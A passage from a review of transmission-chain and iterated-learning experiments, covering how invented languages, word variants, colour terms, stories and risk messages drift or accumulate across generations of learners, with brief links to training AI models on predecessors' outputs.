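The filtered languages also became easier to learn by becoming compositional, though the copying error fell by less, 0.43 on average. In one chain, the ninth student's words had separate parts for colour, shape and motion, with a single exception for a bouncing red circle. This structure had emerged by the sixth generation and lasted to the end, although later students lost or reinterpreted some parts. The filter did not preserve every word, and three of the four chains finished with 16 or fewer.

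Both experiments used the same kind of learner, so the students' biases, including any from their native language, cannot alone explain why one set of chains ended with a few vague words and the other with words built from parts. The difference came from a rule that filtered which examples were passed on. In the convergence theorem, each learner receives an unselected sample of her predecessor's output, and the filter breaks that assumption. The builders of a distillation loop also decide which answers the successor trains on, so they can change where the chain goes in a similar way.

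### Simplification against usefulness

The filter was an artificial substitute for the need to be understood. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) studied that need directly, using simulations and laboratory experiments. Chains of learners who never had to communicate produced degenerate languages, in which many meanings share a word, while chains of pairs who used the language with each other produced structured ones. The paper explains this as a trade-off between compressibility, which learning favours, and expressivity, which communication favours.

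The 27 pictures in the earlier experiments, which combined three colours, three shapes and three motions, illustrate the trade-off. A language that uses the same word for every picture has only one word to learn, but it can't distinguish any of them. A language with an unrelated word for each picture distinguishes them all but has 27 words to learn. A compositional language, with a part for each colour, shape and motion, also distinguishes them all but requires learning only nine parts and a rule for combining them. Pressure to simplify alone leads to the single word, and pressure to be understood alone doesn't favour nine parts over 27 words, so the compositional language is favoured only when both pressures act.

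*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* makes the same point about natural languages, where variants spread if they are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful in communication. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, apply the idea to language models trained on their own output.

Researchers disagree about whether the pressure to simplify has to come from new learners. In the 2015 account it does, so a group that keeps talking without newcomers should not develop a compositional language. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) dispute this. They had groups of four people communicate in an artificial language, changing partners from round to round with no newcomers, and compositional languages emerged within this single generation. Each member still had to learn from three others, which may create enough pressure by itself. If so,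 the amount of learning matters more than the number of generations.

The two sides agree that communication protects distinctions, but it protects only those that people need for the task. The nearest equivalent in Christiano's loop is H's need for answers that combine into a good decision. A distinction that H relies on in every round will probably survive, because losing it would spoil the result. A distinction that matters only in rare emergencies has no such protection during ordinary training, however much H cares about it.

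### A bias that hardly shows in one learner

The languages in these chains changed visibly from the first generation, but Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied a bias that is much harder to see. Speakers of an established language rarely alternate at random between two words for the same thing, whereas speakers of pidgins, the improvised languages of people who share no native tongue, vary a great deal. Reali and Griffiths asked whether learners remove this unpredictable variation.

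Their participants saw six unfamiliar objects ten times each, and each object had two possible names. One object might appear three times with its rarer name and seven times with its more common one. They then chose between the two names ten times for each object. In an experiment with 30 people and no chain, participants seemed to reproduce the mixture they had heard. Those who had heard a name two times out of ten chose it 1.6 times on average, and those who had heard it four times chose it 4.7 times.

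Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task in ten chains of five people. By the fourth generation, every participant used only one name for each object.

Averages from a single generation can miss a bias of this kind. Suppose everyone hears one of two names three times in ten, then settles on a single name, and 30 per cent of them choose the rarer one. The average is still three in ten, although no individual uses both names. Reali and Griffiths checked for this and found that only six of the 30 participants in the first experiment had dropped all variation.

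Their model shows how small the initial difference between learners can be. Each learner estimates how often to use a name, starting from a prior with one adjustable number, c. The prior has the same effect as hearing each name c times before the experiment. A value below 1 means she expects one name to dominate, 1 means she considers all mixtures equally likely, and a higher value means she expects an even mixture. A value of 0.026 fitted the word chains best.

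One way to measure variation is the chance that two of a learner's ten answers about the same object differ. If the seed uses each name five times, this chance starts at 56 per cent. The figures in the table follow from the model, assuming that learners sample from their posterior.

| Learners' prior | After 1 generation | After 4 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects one name to dominate (c = 0.026) | 45% | 25% | 9% | 2% |
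| Considers all mixtures equally likely (c = 1) | 46% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Expects an even mixture (c = 4.38) | 47% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

After one generation, the three kinds of learner differ by about one percentage point each, which is too little to detect without a very large sample, but after ten generations they are easy to tell apart.

Chance and bias both contribute to this result. Because a learner's choices are partly random, the count for a name moves up or down by about two from one generation to the next, until one name takes all ten places. The prior then affects how likely the other name is to return. A learner with c = 0.026 who has heard only one name has a 98 per cent chance of using only that name, compared with 52 per cent for a learner who considers all mixtures equally likely. The bias thus has its largest effect on learners who hear no variation, and an experiment that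 gives a single generation an even mixture tests the bias where its effect is smallest. Counting how often a lost variant returns would be more informative, both in these experiments and in chains of AI models.

The model also underestimates how fast people regularised. At the fitted value, a quarter of the pairs of answers should still have differed four generations after an even start, but in the experiment none did. Reali and Griffiths consider the fit good overall, and it was better for sampling learners than for maximisers. Still, the participants must have tended to settle on one name more strongly than the fitted prior implies. The bias was nearly invisible in the group averages, but this does not show that it was nearly absent from each person.

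A sceptic might suspect that any chain loses variation, whatever its learners expect. To rule this out, Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains in which participants watched ten coin flips and predicted the next ten. They arranged for the first participants to see nine heads and one tail, or the reverse, by secretly switching to a coin with two identical faces. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved back towards an even split. The same procedure therefore led to uniformity with words and to variety with coins, in line with what people expect of each. (The value of 4.38 in the table is the one that best fitted the coin chains.)

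The tenth coin chain started with a participant who saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails. Everyone after that saw and predicted only extreme sequences. A model in which people give a 5 per cent probability to a trick coin fitted the data significantly better than one without that possibility. The first participant's answer determined whether everyone else in the chain's five generations expected a trick coin or an ordinary one.

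*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes an experiment by Smith and Wonnacott in which chains of adults learned a miniature language about moving animals. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared from this language too, even though people are most likely to reproduce the variation they hear when they are adults and the task is fairly simple.

### Colour words in the laboratory and in the world

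Drift in an invented language is hard to compare with change in real cultures, because the language has no counterpart outside the laboratory. Colour words make a comparison possible, because languages with few of them tend to divide the colours in similar ways. A language with three, for instance, usually has one each for light, dark and reddish colours. The World Colour Survey documented such patterns by asking speakers of 110 languages in non-industrial societies to name 330 colour chips.

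Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran 30 chains of 13 people, all using the same 330 colours. Each chain had between two and six invented words. Each participant saw six examples of every word and then labelled all 330 colours, so the bottleneck let through at most 36 labelled colours. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting can have played little part in any drift. Twenty of the chains started from a random assignment of words to colours.

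Xu and colleagues measured the distance between two languages by how differently they divide the same set of colours. In the chains with random seeds, the average distance between the invented languages and the real languages in the survey fell quickly. From the fourth generation onwards, it was not significantly different from the average distance between the real languages themselves.

Part of the improvement was inevitable once participants gave neighbouring colours the same word, because any tidy division resembles a real language more than a random scatter does. The researchers therefore shifted the final languages along the range of hues, which moved their boundaries but kept them just as tidy. The shifted versions matched the survey significantly worse, so the original boundaries were roughly where real languages put them.

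A harder objection is that all the participants spoke English. The researchers asked nine other English speakers to sort the colours using six English words. The chains' final languages differed more from these nine systems than the nine differed from one another, so participants probably did not just give English categories new names. English, or having learned any language at all, may still have influenced them. Xu and colleagues say that a proper control would need speakers of many languages, including people from non-industrial societies, and would be as large an undertaking as the survey. Even so, their result is the best reason to think that drift in laboratory chains can predict what happens outside the laboratory.

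### Few chains and similar learners

These experiments are smaller than their participant counts suggest, because people in the same chain influence each other and only the chains are independent. The 80 students in the alien-language study therefore amount to eight observations. *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task* reanalysed that study's data and found that compositionality first rose and then apparently fell. It attributes the fall to chance in a data set of only four chains, and its own study used 24. The general trend towards languages that are easier to learn has held up across different tasks and laboratories, but the finer details of any one curve are less reliable.

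The chains were also short, with between five and 13 people in each. That is enough to show which way the material moves, but not whether a chain that has settled would stay there for another 50 generations. The few chains that settled on a falling line, for example, might have left it later. This may matter less for distillation than for the theorem, since developers might not run more than a dozen rounds either.

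The experimenters used mostly arbitrary material and chose its structure. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* points out that the meanings in such experiments typically form a small, fixed set with a few clear dimensions. Pictures that combine three shapes, three colours and three motions are well suited to a language whose words have one part for shape, one for colour and one for motion. The experiment by Xu and colleagues is a partial exception because colours vary continuously, but the researchers still fixed the number of words available.

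Learners also can't check arbitrary material for errors. A student taught that a spiralling triangle is called "poi" can't tell that the first speaker called it something else, whereas someone given a wrong answer to a sum can notice the error and correct it. Chains of meaningless words therefore probably exaggerate the drift to expect where learners can check what they receive. They may be a better guide to drift in style, convention or judgement, which learners often can't check.

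Finally, the learners in each experiment were much alike, often students at a single university, which makes a clear end point more likely. In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, the strongest biases came to dominate mixed chains, but experiments have largely not tested how quickly this would happen with people. The human results so far therefore give little idea of how far the later models in a long line would change if a developer replaced one model with another of a different design.

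## Human chains that retell stories and facts

Unlike the invented languages, stories and reports use words people already understand, often on subjects they have opinions about. One part of a text can also last while the rest disappears, so a single measure of drift can fail to distinguish three changes: people lose details, replace the unexpected with the expected, and preserve some kinds of content more than others.

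Suppose people pass on three points from a varnish label: the varnish is safe to use indoors if a window is open, it can catch fire near a flame, and brushes should not be rinsed in water. Someone who retells the first point as "safe to use indoors" has lost a detail. Someone who says to rinse the brushes in water, as people do after most painting jobs, has replaced an unexpected instruction with an expected one. If only the fire risk remains after ten retellings, the warning about fire has lasted longer than the reassurance about indoor use.

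### Predictions made in advance

Bartlett used many kinds of text in his chains, from folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, the gist usually survived, and folk tales were retold more accurately than the other texts. Bartlett thought this was because people know how a typical folk tale goes and can use that knowledge to rebuild one.

Because Bartlett inferred his participants' expectations from the changes they made, he could have explained almost any outcome. He could have said that a ghost vanished from a story because it was too unfamiliar to remember, or that it survived because it was too striking to forget. Both explanations are plausible. Mesoudi and Whiten cite an experiment by Barrett and Nyhof in which descriptions that broke a few everyday intuitions were passed on better than ordinary or thoroughly bizarre ones.

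Later researchers avoided this problem by classifying their material before the chains began. In 2006 Mesoudi, Whiten and Robin Dunbar predicted that social information would survive best, based on the theory that human intelligence evolved to keep track of social relationships. For *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn had 106 people rate 17 urban legends for social content, survival value and other qualities, and used the ratings to choose legends for their chains.

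Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, wrote three short stories with seven endings each, and 100 people rated how surprising each version was. Retelling did not push all the stories towards a middling level of surprise, although the researchers had predicted it would. This is a good sign for the method, because it shows that the experiment can contradict a prediction made in advance.

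### Loss of detail

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) contains the fullest record of the information that disappears. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles with differing views on Triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial chemical. This person then discussed Triclosan, with the computer switched off, with a second participant, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the recorded conversations, analysing up to ten people per chain.

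In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second speaker repeated 13 and the last repeated three, all three distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start and then settled at about one piece in five per step. At that rate, the tenth speaker would repeat about a fifth of what the third speaker said.

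Which facts about Triclosan survived depended largely on chance. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breast-feeding and a third on environmental damage. At the first position, on average 53 per cent of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position the figure was 87 per cent. It would have fallen if every chain had kept the same few facts. Moussaïd and colleagues also found no significant difference in loss rates between side effects, personal anecdotes and other categories of information.

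Breithaupt and colleagues ran 285 chains of three people and also found that loss was fastest at the start. The first retelling shortened the stories by 55 per cent on average, and by the third they were 77 per cent shorter than the originals. Of the 20 to 24 details the researchers had listed for each story, five or six remained. What is left may also become vaguer. In an earlier experiment that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, people recounted everyday events in increasingly abstract terms, so that the separate steps of a restaurant visit might become "they went out for dinner".

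Instructions that depend on a small qualification, such as a dose, a date or an exception, are most at risk from this kind of loss. None of these experiments tested qualifications separately, but there is little reason to think they would last better than other details. Their loss is also hard to notice because the shortened instruction still makes sense. For example, "safe to use indoors with a window open" could become "safe to use indoors", which permits more than the manufacturer intended. A long list of equally important steps is vulnerable in another way, since different chains would probably lose different steps.

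### Replacement by the expected

Replacement can be harder to detect than loss because it doesn't necessarily shorten the text. Breithaupt and colleagues used a story about a student called Robert who doesn't know the answers to an exam. In its most surprising version, he finds a love letter from his teacher with the answers in it. After three retellings in one chain, he instead panics, steals the answer sheet and cheats his way to an A. Stealing the answers is more ordinary than finding them in a teacher's love letter, and a reader of the final version would have no reason to suspect a change.

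Replacement may also take longer to appear. The psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima had people retell a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* reports that the first two generations still reproduced the contradictory details. Yet Mesoudi and Whiten list the study among those in which the material gradually converged on the stereotypes. An experimenter who stopped after one or two retellings could therefore have concluded that stereotypes had little effect. In the other experiments, by contrast, the most detail was lost in the first retelling.

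People are most likely to replace an instruction when it contradicts normal practice. Those who half-remember a rule about brushes and water tend to fill the gap with what they usually do, which in this case is what the label forbids. This is worse than omitting the rule, because the next person receives a confident instruction to do the wrong thing and doesn't see that there is anything to ask about. A rule odd enough to be memorable might escape this, if Barrett and Nyhof's finding extends to instructions.

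### Selective survival

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar sent social and non-social texts down their chains. The social texts described relationships and interactions between other people. Some were gossip, such as an illicit affair, and others were everyday interactions, such as one person giving another directions. The non-social texts described one individual dealing with the physical environment, or the environment alone. Participants passed on more of the social material, and more accurately. The researchers were surprised that participants passed on everyday interactions as well as they did gossip.

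Breithaupt and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people simply retell stories better than facts. The second experiment in the 2006 study is partial evidence against this, because it controlled for how well each text held together as a narrative and the social advantage remained. Still, varying only one quality of a text is difficult. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, for example, people were especially likely to pass on details that broke intuitions about living things. Many of these details were also repetitive, with spiders turning into other animals four times in a row, and the authors accept that the repetition may have made them easier to recall.

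Stubbersfield and colleagues compared social content with information relevant to survival, such as contaminated food or violence. Sixty people passed on urban legends and a control text about the formation of Cheddar Gorge, a limestone gorge in England. They recalled all the legends more accurately than the control text, and legends with social content more accurately than those with survival information alone. In a separate study, 30 people showed no significant preference for any type of legend when they ranked which ones they wanted to read or pass on. The difference in the chains therefore probably came from memory, and not from a greater wish to share social stories. (Acerbi and Stubbersfield have since put material from human studies of this kind through ChatGPT.)

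Negative statements also tend to outlast positive ones. On curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to conversations about Triclosan, about 24 per cent of the negative statements and 11 per cent of the positive ones remained at the tenth position. The chains lost facts at random, so each kept a different set, but the tone drifted in one direction, from a balanced set of articles to a mainly negative message.

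There are at least two explanations for the direction. People may have a general preference for passing on bad news, or these participants may already have been wary of chemicals. Only one of them had heard of Triclosan, so the researchers asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead, and average concern was about 65 out of 100. The participants who thought Triclosan less dangerous tended to tone the message down, which supports the second explanation. But the correlation was only 0.25, and the researchers measured these opinions after the conversations, so the opinions may partly reflect what participants had just heard and said.

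In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran seven chains on nuclear energy, which many people dread, and seven on food additives, which cause less alarm. The first person in each chain read four documents with a total of 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and each participant wrote a message for the next. Messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain, while those about food additives did not. Across all positions, 74 per cent of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives.

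Jagiello and Hills's data do not quite establish their conclusion that negativity grows faster for dreaded subjects. A direct test found no significant difference in the rate of change between nuclear energy and food additives, though seven chains per subject may be too few to detect one. The higher overall negativity for nuclear energy is better supported. Messages about food additives were also mostly negative, even though participants' average concern about the subject was only 36 out of 100. That fits a general preference for bad news better than it fits the idea that chains merely reflect their members' opinions, though a level of concern and a share of negative statements are not strictly comparable.

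If these results carry over to instructions, the caveats most likely to disappear are reassurances and statements about the limits of a danger. People would still pass on the varnish's fire risk after they had stopped mentioning that it is safe with a window open, and those at the end of the chain might avoid a useful product. Impersonal technical conditions would also be less likely to survive than an anecdote about a neighbour who set fire to his shed. However, people who see no danger in varnish might drop the warning instead, just as the more relaxed participants in the Triclosan study tended to leave out the negative statements.

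### Impressions that outlast the facts

People can remember the overall impression a message made after they forget the facts behind it. Moussaïd and colleagues found that listeners' opinions of Triclosan moved towards the tone of what they heard, and that speakers tended to slant the message towards their own opinions. Together, these tendencies form a feedback loop, which the researchers simulated.

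In the simulation, each listener moves part of the way from her initial opinion towards the tone of the message. She then passes the message on, and is more likely to add statements she agrees with and drop those she doesn't. Suppose everyone starts with a concern of 60 out of 100 and moves halfway. Because they lean slightly towards concern, negative statements accumulate. Once the message is entirely negative, each new listener moves halfway from 60 to 100 and ends at 80. The chains of maximisers also exaggerated a weak bias. If everyone starts at an extreme, the message comes to match their opinion, whatever its original content, and then no longer changes anyone's mind.

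The experimental evidence for the listener's half of the loop, in which the message changes her opinion, is weaker than it first appears. The researchers found a correlation of 0.55 between the change in each person's opinion and the gap between the message and her initial opinion. Both quantities subtract the same initial score, so three unrelated scores with equal spread would give a correlation of 0.5 by arithmetic alone. The regression by Jagiello and Hills is more convincing because it controlled for each person's initial opinion and prior knowledge, and the negativity of the message still predicted how far her opinion changed. People who knew more about the subject changed their opinions less.

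Breithaupt and colleagues found that new raters judged stories to be about as surprising after three retellings as the originals, whether the originals were dull or startling. Ratings fell by an average of about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 7, and nearly all of that drop came in the first retelling. Surprise was preserved much better than the details, three-quarters of which were lost.

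Part of the explanation is that half of the final versions kept the surprising event in full and another fifth kept part of it. The 31 per cent that lost it entirely are more interesting. The table gives the correlation between the surprise ratings of the original and final versions, where 1 means the ratings rose and fell exactly together and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Story | Event kept | Event partly kept | Event lost |
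|---|---|---|---|
| Jason | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Sarah | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Robert | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

In at least two of the three stories, retellings stayed somewhat surprising after the event that caused the surprise had disappeared. Breithaupt and colleagues suggest that people try, perhaps without realising it, to surprise the next reader as much as the story surprised them. In the chain that replaced Robert's love letter with a theft, the surprise rating fell only from 6.1 to 5.9. But the theft may have developed out of the letter, since both are improper ways to get the answers. Some of the remaining correlation could therefore come from traces of the original event that the coders did not count. The study also measured only surprise, and fear or sadness might behave differently.

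An impression can mislead people once the facts behind it are lost. Someone who hears an alarming account of the varnish may pass on the alarm but forget that the danger comes from open flames. The next person then knows to be careful with the varnish, but doesn't know to keep it away from flames.

### One reading and no reward for accuracy

These experiments made faithful transmission difficult. Most participants received the material once and then relied on memory. Breithaupt and colleagues asked people to retell the stories in their own words, and they cite earlier work in which people who were told to be accurate gave more detailed retellings. Their participants earned about six dollars an hour, those in the Triclosan study received a flat fee of 15 euros, and Jagiello and Hills offered a chance to win a £20 voucher. None of these payments rewarded accuracy. *The impact of insufficient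 sleep on the serial reproduction of information*, which reused the stories about Robert, Sarah and Jason, also reports a choice not to pay for performance. The loss rates therefore reflect what people do when little depends on the details, and a nurse handing over a patient would presumably take more care.

A typical participant also had only one source and no access to the original. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites an experiment in which material survived better when participants learned once from each of two people than when they learned twice from the same person.

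Jagiello and Hills tested the effect of access to the original. They split each chain at the sixth position, where one participant saw only the previous message and another also saw the documents given to the first participant. The documents reduced the share of distorted statements from 61 to 20 per cent and led people to add many more new statements. They did not make messages about nuclear energy significantly less negative, and these messages remained more negative than at the start of the chain. The researchers suggest that the previous message had already influenced how people read the documents. With seven chains on nuclear energy, the test could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone, so the evidence that the original helps with facts is stronger than the evidence that it fails to help with tone.

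*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* points out that experimental chains quickly disrupt a story, whereas some folktales outside the laboratory have remained fairly stable for centuries or even millennia. These tales are a biased sample, because nobody can count the ones that changed beyond recognition or died out. Mesoudi and Whiten cite work suggesting that such tales last because their content is abstract and easy to rebuild. A list of exceptions to a safety rule is neither abstract nor easy to rebuild, and its survival would depend much more on whether people could check it.

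## Human chains that keep or improve what they pass on

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, tested whether a chain of people could get better at tasks whose results they could check themselves, for example by throwing a paper aeroplane. In ten chains of ten people, each person folded a sheet of paper into a plane that should fly as far as possible. In ten more chains, each person built the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, watched the others for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. People could talk to each other, and the earlier planes and towers stayed on display with their distances or heights written beside them.

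The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. The towers grew from 34 to 53 centimetres. The tower result is weaker, because the difference between the first and tenth towers was significant only on a one-tailed test for improvement. The trend over all ten positions was clear in both tasks. However, some of the gain can be explained without a long chain, because the first person in each chain had nobody to watch.

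These chains also drifted in a common direction. Raters who compared photographs of the planes found late ones from different chains more alike than early ones, and the same was true of the towers. The alien languages had drifted towards whatever was easy for students to learn, whereas the planes and towers seem to have drifted largely towards what flew well or stood up. People's existing ideas about paper planes may also have contributed.

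### A faster wheel and no better theory

A product can improve without its makers learning why it works. In a later experiment, students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries. Everyone after the first student in a chain saw the predecessor's last two settings and how well each had worked. They also earned more if the next student did well too.

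In 14 chains of five students, the wheel's average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154. After their tries, the students also looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The average score was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth, so the chains made the wheel faster without improving the students' understanding of it.

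In 14 other chains, each student could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next one. The wheel's speed rose at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed. The speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and whether their centre of mass starts in a position that helps the wheel get moving. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about the first factor, 17 received one about the second, and only six received one that covered both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories.

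Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, so they saw less of the other factor's effects. They then did better on questions about the first factor and worse on questions about the second. Their wheels were no slower as a result, but narrowing the search in this way might do more harm in a problem with dozens of factors.

### What fresh evidence can do

The convergence theorem assumes that a learner's only evidence is what her teacher produced. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) also gave each learner observations of the world, and varied what she received from her teacher. They worked out what would happen with ideal Bayesian learners and also ran the chains with people.

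*Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people had to learn a mathematical function. In one version, each person received her predecessor's examples mixed with real observations and could not tell them apart. People at the end of these chains did no better than someone who had only her own observations. In the other version, each person learned how plausible her predecessor found every hypothesis, and people in the chains eventually found the right function.

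The second version works because each learner's posterior becomes the next learner's prior. After n learners, with d₁ to dₙ as their separate observations, the belief is

P(h|d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(h) P(d₁|h) … P(dₙ|h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last learner believes what she would if she had made all the observations herself. The original prior, P(h), enters only once, rather than at every step as in the convergence theorem, so the accumulated evidence can outweigh it.

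People usually tell each other their verdict, not how plausible they find each hypothesis, so the listener has to guess how much evidence was behind it. To illustrate the problem with an invented example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, with both equally likely beforehand, and each person in a chain flips it ten times. A person working alone identifies the bias correctly 73 per cent of the time.

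If each person passes on her odds, the second person effectively has 20 flips to go on, and the tenth has 100. If each passes on only a verdict, the second person has to decide how much weight to give it. If she treats it as the result of ten flips, she should overrule it only when at least seven of her own ten flips go against it. She then corrects a wrong verdict with probability 0.382 and overturns a correct one with probability 0.055. If everyone follows this rule, the share of correct verdicts can't rise above 0.382/(0.382 + 0.055), or 87 per cent.

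| Person in the chain | Correct if people pass on their odds | Correct if people pass on only a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 90% | 85% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% |

The two chains look nearly the same at first, so a short experiment could miss the plateau.

Whalen and colleagues found much the same pattern with people. They recruited 927 participants for 45 chains of 10 to 30 people. Each participant decided which of eight blocks were "blickets". A machine lit up 90 per cent of the time for a blicket and 10 per cent of the time for any other block. Participants saw two, four or six of the blocks tested on the machine, five times each, and everyone after the first person in a chain also received the previous person's verdicts on all eight.

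When each person saw two blocks tested, the first few people to receive a verdict made significantly fewer errors than those who started the chains. In most conditions, the chains then stopped improving before they reached the right answer. The amount of improvement depended on how many blocks people saw tested and how complicated the category was. A category such as "all the cubes" is easier to recover than one that depends on colour, shape and markings together.

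Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, disputes the claim that knowledge accumulates only when people communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. She accepts that such communication speeds up accumulation, but argues that if accumulation required it, nobody could explain how people acquired the ability to communicate these beliefs.

The wheel experiment supports her, since students who received only settings and results still built faster wheels. They could see from the results which settings were worth keeping, whereas the people given unmarked examples in Beppu and Griffiths's experiment could not tell good examples from bad. Behaviour alone may therefore be enough if there is a reliable sign of how well it worked.

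### A limit on what each learner can pass on

Learners can pass on a complete belief, a bare verdict, or something in between. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) explored this range in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, using a mathematical model without human participants. The learners in the model estimate the probabilities of an event's three possible outcomes, which are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each learner sees one outcome, updates its belief and sends that belief to a learner in the next generation through a channel that carries a limited number of bits. The receiver uses what arrives as its starting belief.

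A belief in this model is a set of three counts. A learner with no information starts at (1, 1, 1) and moves to (2, 1, 1) if she sees the first outcome. When the channel's capacity is zero bits, it usually delivers (4, 4, 4), whatever the sender believed, because that is the best guess on average. The receiver then starts as if she had already seen each outcome three times. This gives her some confidence in a false belief, and she needs more evidence to correct it than someone who had heard nothing.

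After 20 generations, learners with channels of two or three bits were less accurate than learners whose channels carried nothing. Below about seven bits, later generations did worse than the first and never recovered. Between about 7.5 and ten bits, accuracy often dropped for a few generations, improved for a while and then levelled off. Some beliefs, which Prystawski and colleagues describe as "hard to talk about", almost never got through channels of this size intact. A chain that needed one of them to reach a better belief could get stuck. Above ten bits, the chains did almost as well as with perfect communication.

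These thresholds are specific to one small task, but the overall pattern held when Prystawski and colleagues changed the settings. The bad results at low capacity also depend on the learner accepting whatever she receives. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that real animals would probably learn for themselves when social information is that poor. When a model is trained on its predecessor's answers, only its developers can make that switch.

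The paper also proves a general limit. Suppose the truth is one of N equally likely possibilities. The probability that the chain fails to identify it is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ N

Here I is the smaller of two totals, both in bits. One is the information that passes from learner to learner over the whole chain. The other is the information about the truth in the first learner's prior and in everyone's observations, counting only what each observation adds to what the learner already believes. With 1,024 possibilities, log₂ N is 10. If the prior and the observations together supply only four bits, the chain fails at least half the time, however well its members communicate.

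### Choosing whom to copy

Some methods are hard to pass on even when they clearly work better. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, studied how such methods survive. They had 3,450 people sort six images into a hidden order. The participants were divided into 20 populations, each of which ran for 12 generations. A participant chose two images to compare, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more if they used fewer comparisons.

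The more efficient of two sorting methods can be harder to learn. The first method compares the image in position one with the image in every later position, then does the same for position two, and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons in the same order, so an observer can memorise the list. The second takes each image in turn and moves it left until it stops swapping. It needs a calculated average of about 11 comparisons. But each comparison depends on whether the last pair swapped, so two demonstrations can look quite different, and the observer has to work out the rule behind them.

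Participants in Thompson and colleagues' experiment discovered several sorting algorithms that computer scientists already knew. When participants could choose whom to learn from, complex algorithms persisted. In populations without this choice, complex algorithms often died out, and people converged on ones that were easier to pass on but performed measurably worse.

When learners can choose whom to copy, people who have learned a difficult method get more pupils, though the method is no easier to learn. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10 per cent of a population use a good method, that only 40 per cent of their pupils manage to learn it, and that nobody rediscovers it. If each pupil gets a single teacher at random, the share of people using the method falls by 60 per cent in each generation. If each pupil can look at five people and copy a user of the method whenever there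 is one among them, the share rises to about 36 per cent within 12 generations and stays there.

With only two people to choose from, the share falls below 1 per cent in the same time. In this example, a rare method can spread only if the number of people to choose from, multiplied by the chance of learning from a good one, is greater than one. The product is 2 for five people and 0.8 for two. Selection can therefore make up for poor copying, but only to a degree. Similarly, when Prystawski and colleagues let the learners in their model choose successful teachers, this partly compensated for a channel with less capacity.

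Contact with more people is not enough if the learner gains nothing from being able to choose among them. In Caldwell and Millen's chains, participants in the middle overlapped with six others and those at either end with three, but their planes and towers did not differ significantly. The comparison is crude because it groups the first person in each chain with the last. Everyone could also see the displayed work and its measurements, which may have mattered more than how many builders they met.

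### Correcting for a shared bias

People can choose the best teacher only if they can recognise her. If they can't, they may rely on what most others think, and the others may all lean the same way. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) used a simple artificial decision task to study a motivational bias, the tendency to favour the answer one would like to be true. In 40 populations that evolved independently, they found that participants in a social network made biased decisions more often than those who worked alone.

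In *Population-level amplification of perceptual bias*, Hardy and colleagues analysed how people in a network make decisions when what they stand to gain biases their perceptions, and predicted that social interaction could amplify even weak biases. Each person adds her own bias to judgements that already contain everyone else's, then passes on the result as if it were independent evidence.

They tested resampling as a remedy, which changes the set of judgements that each person sees. Suppose people look at a picture with equal numbers of blue and green dots, and 70 per cent say "blue" because that answer pays better. A newcomer who sees ten of their answers will typically see seven for blue and take this as evidence that there are more blue dots. A program could instead pick the answers she sees, giving each "blue" three-sevenths of the chance it gives each "green". She would then see an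 even split on average, which more fairly reflects what the others saw.

Resampling reduced the amplification of bias in the experiments by Hardy and colleagues. Unlike selection, the correction in the invented case doesn't require a score for each person, so it might work for questions where nobody can check the answer. It does require an estimate of the bias, which one could get by reversing which answer pays better and counting how many people change their answers. A bias would be much harder to estimate if nothing the experimenter can vary affects it. A wrong estimate would push the population in a new direction.

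### A better solution that soon disappeared

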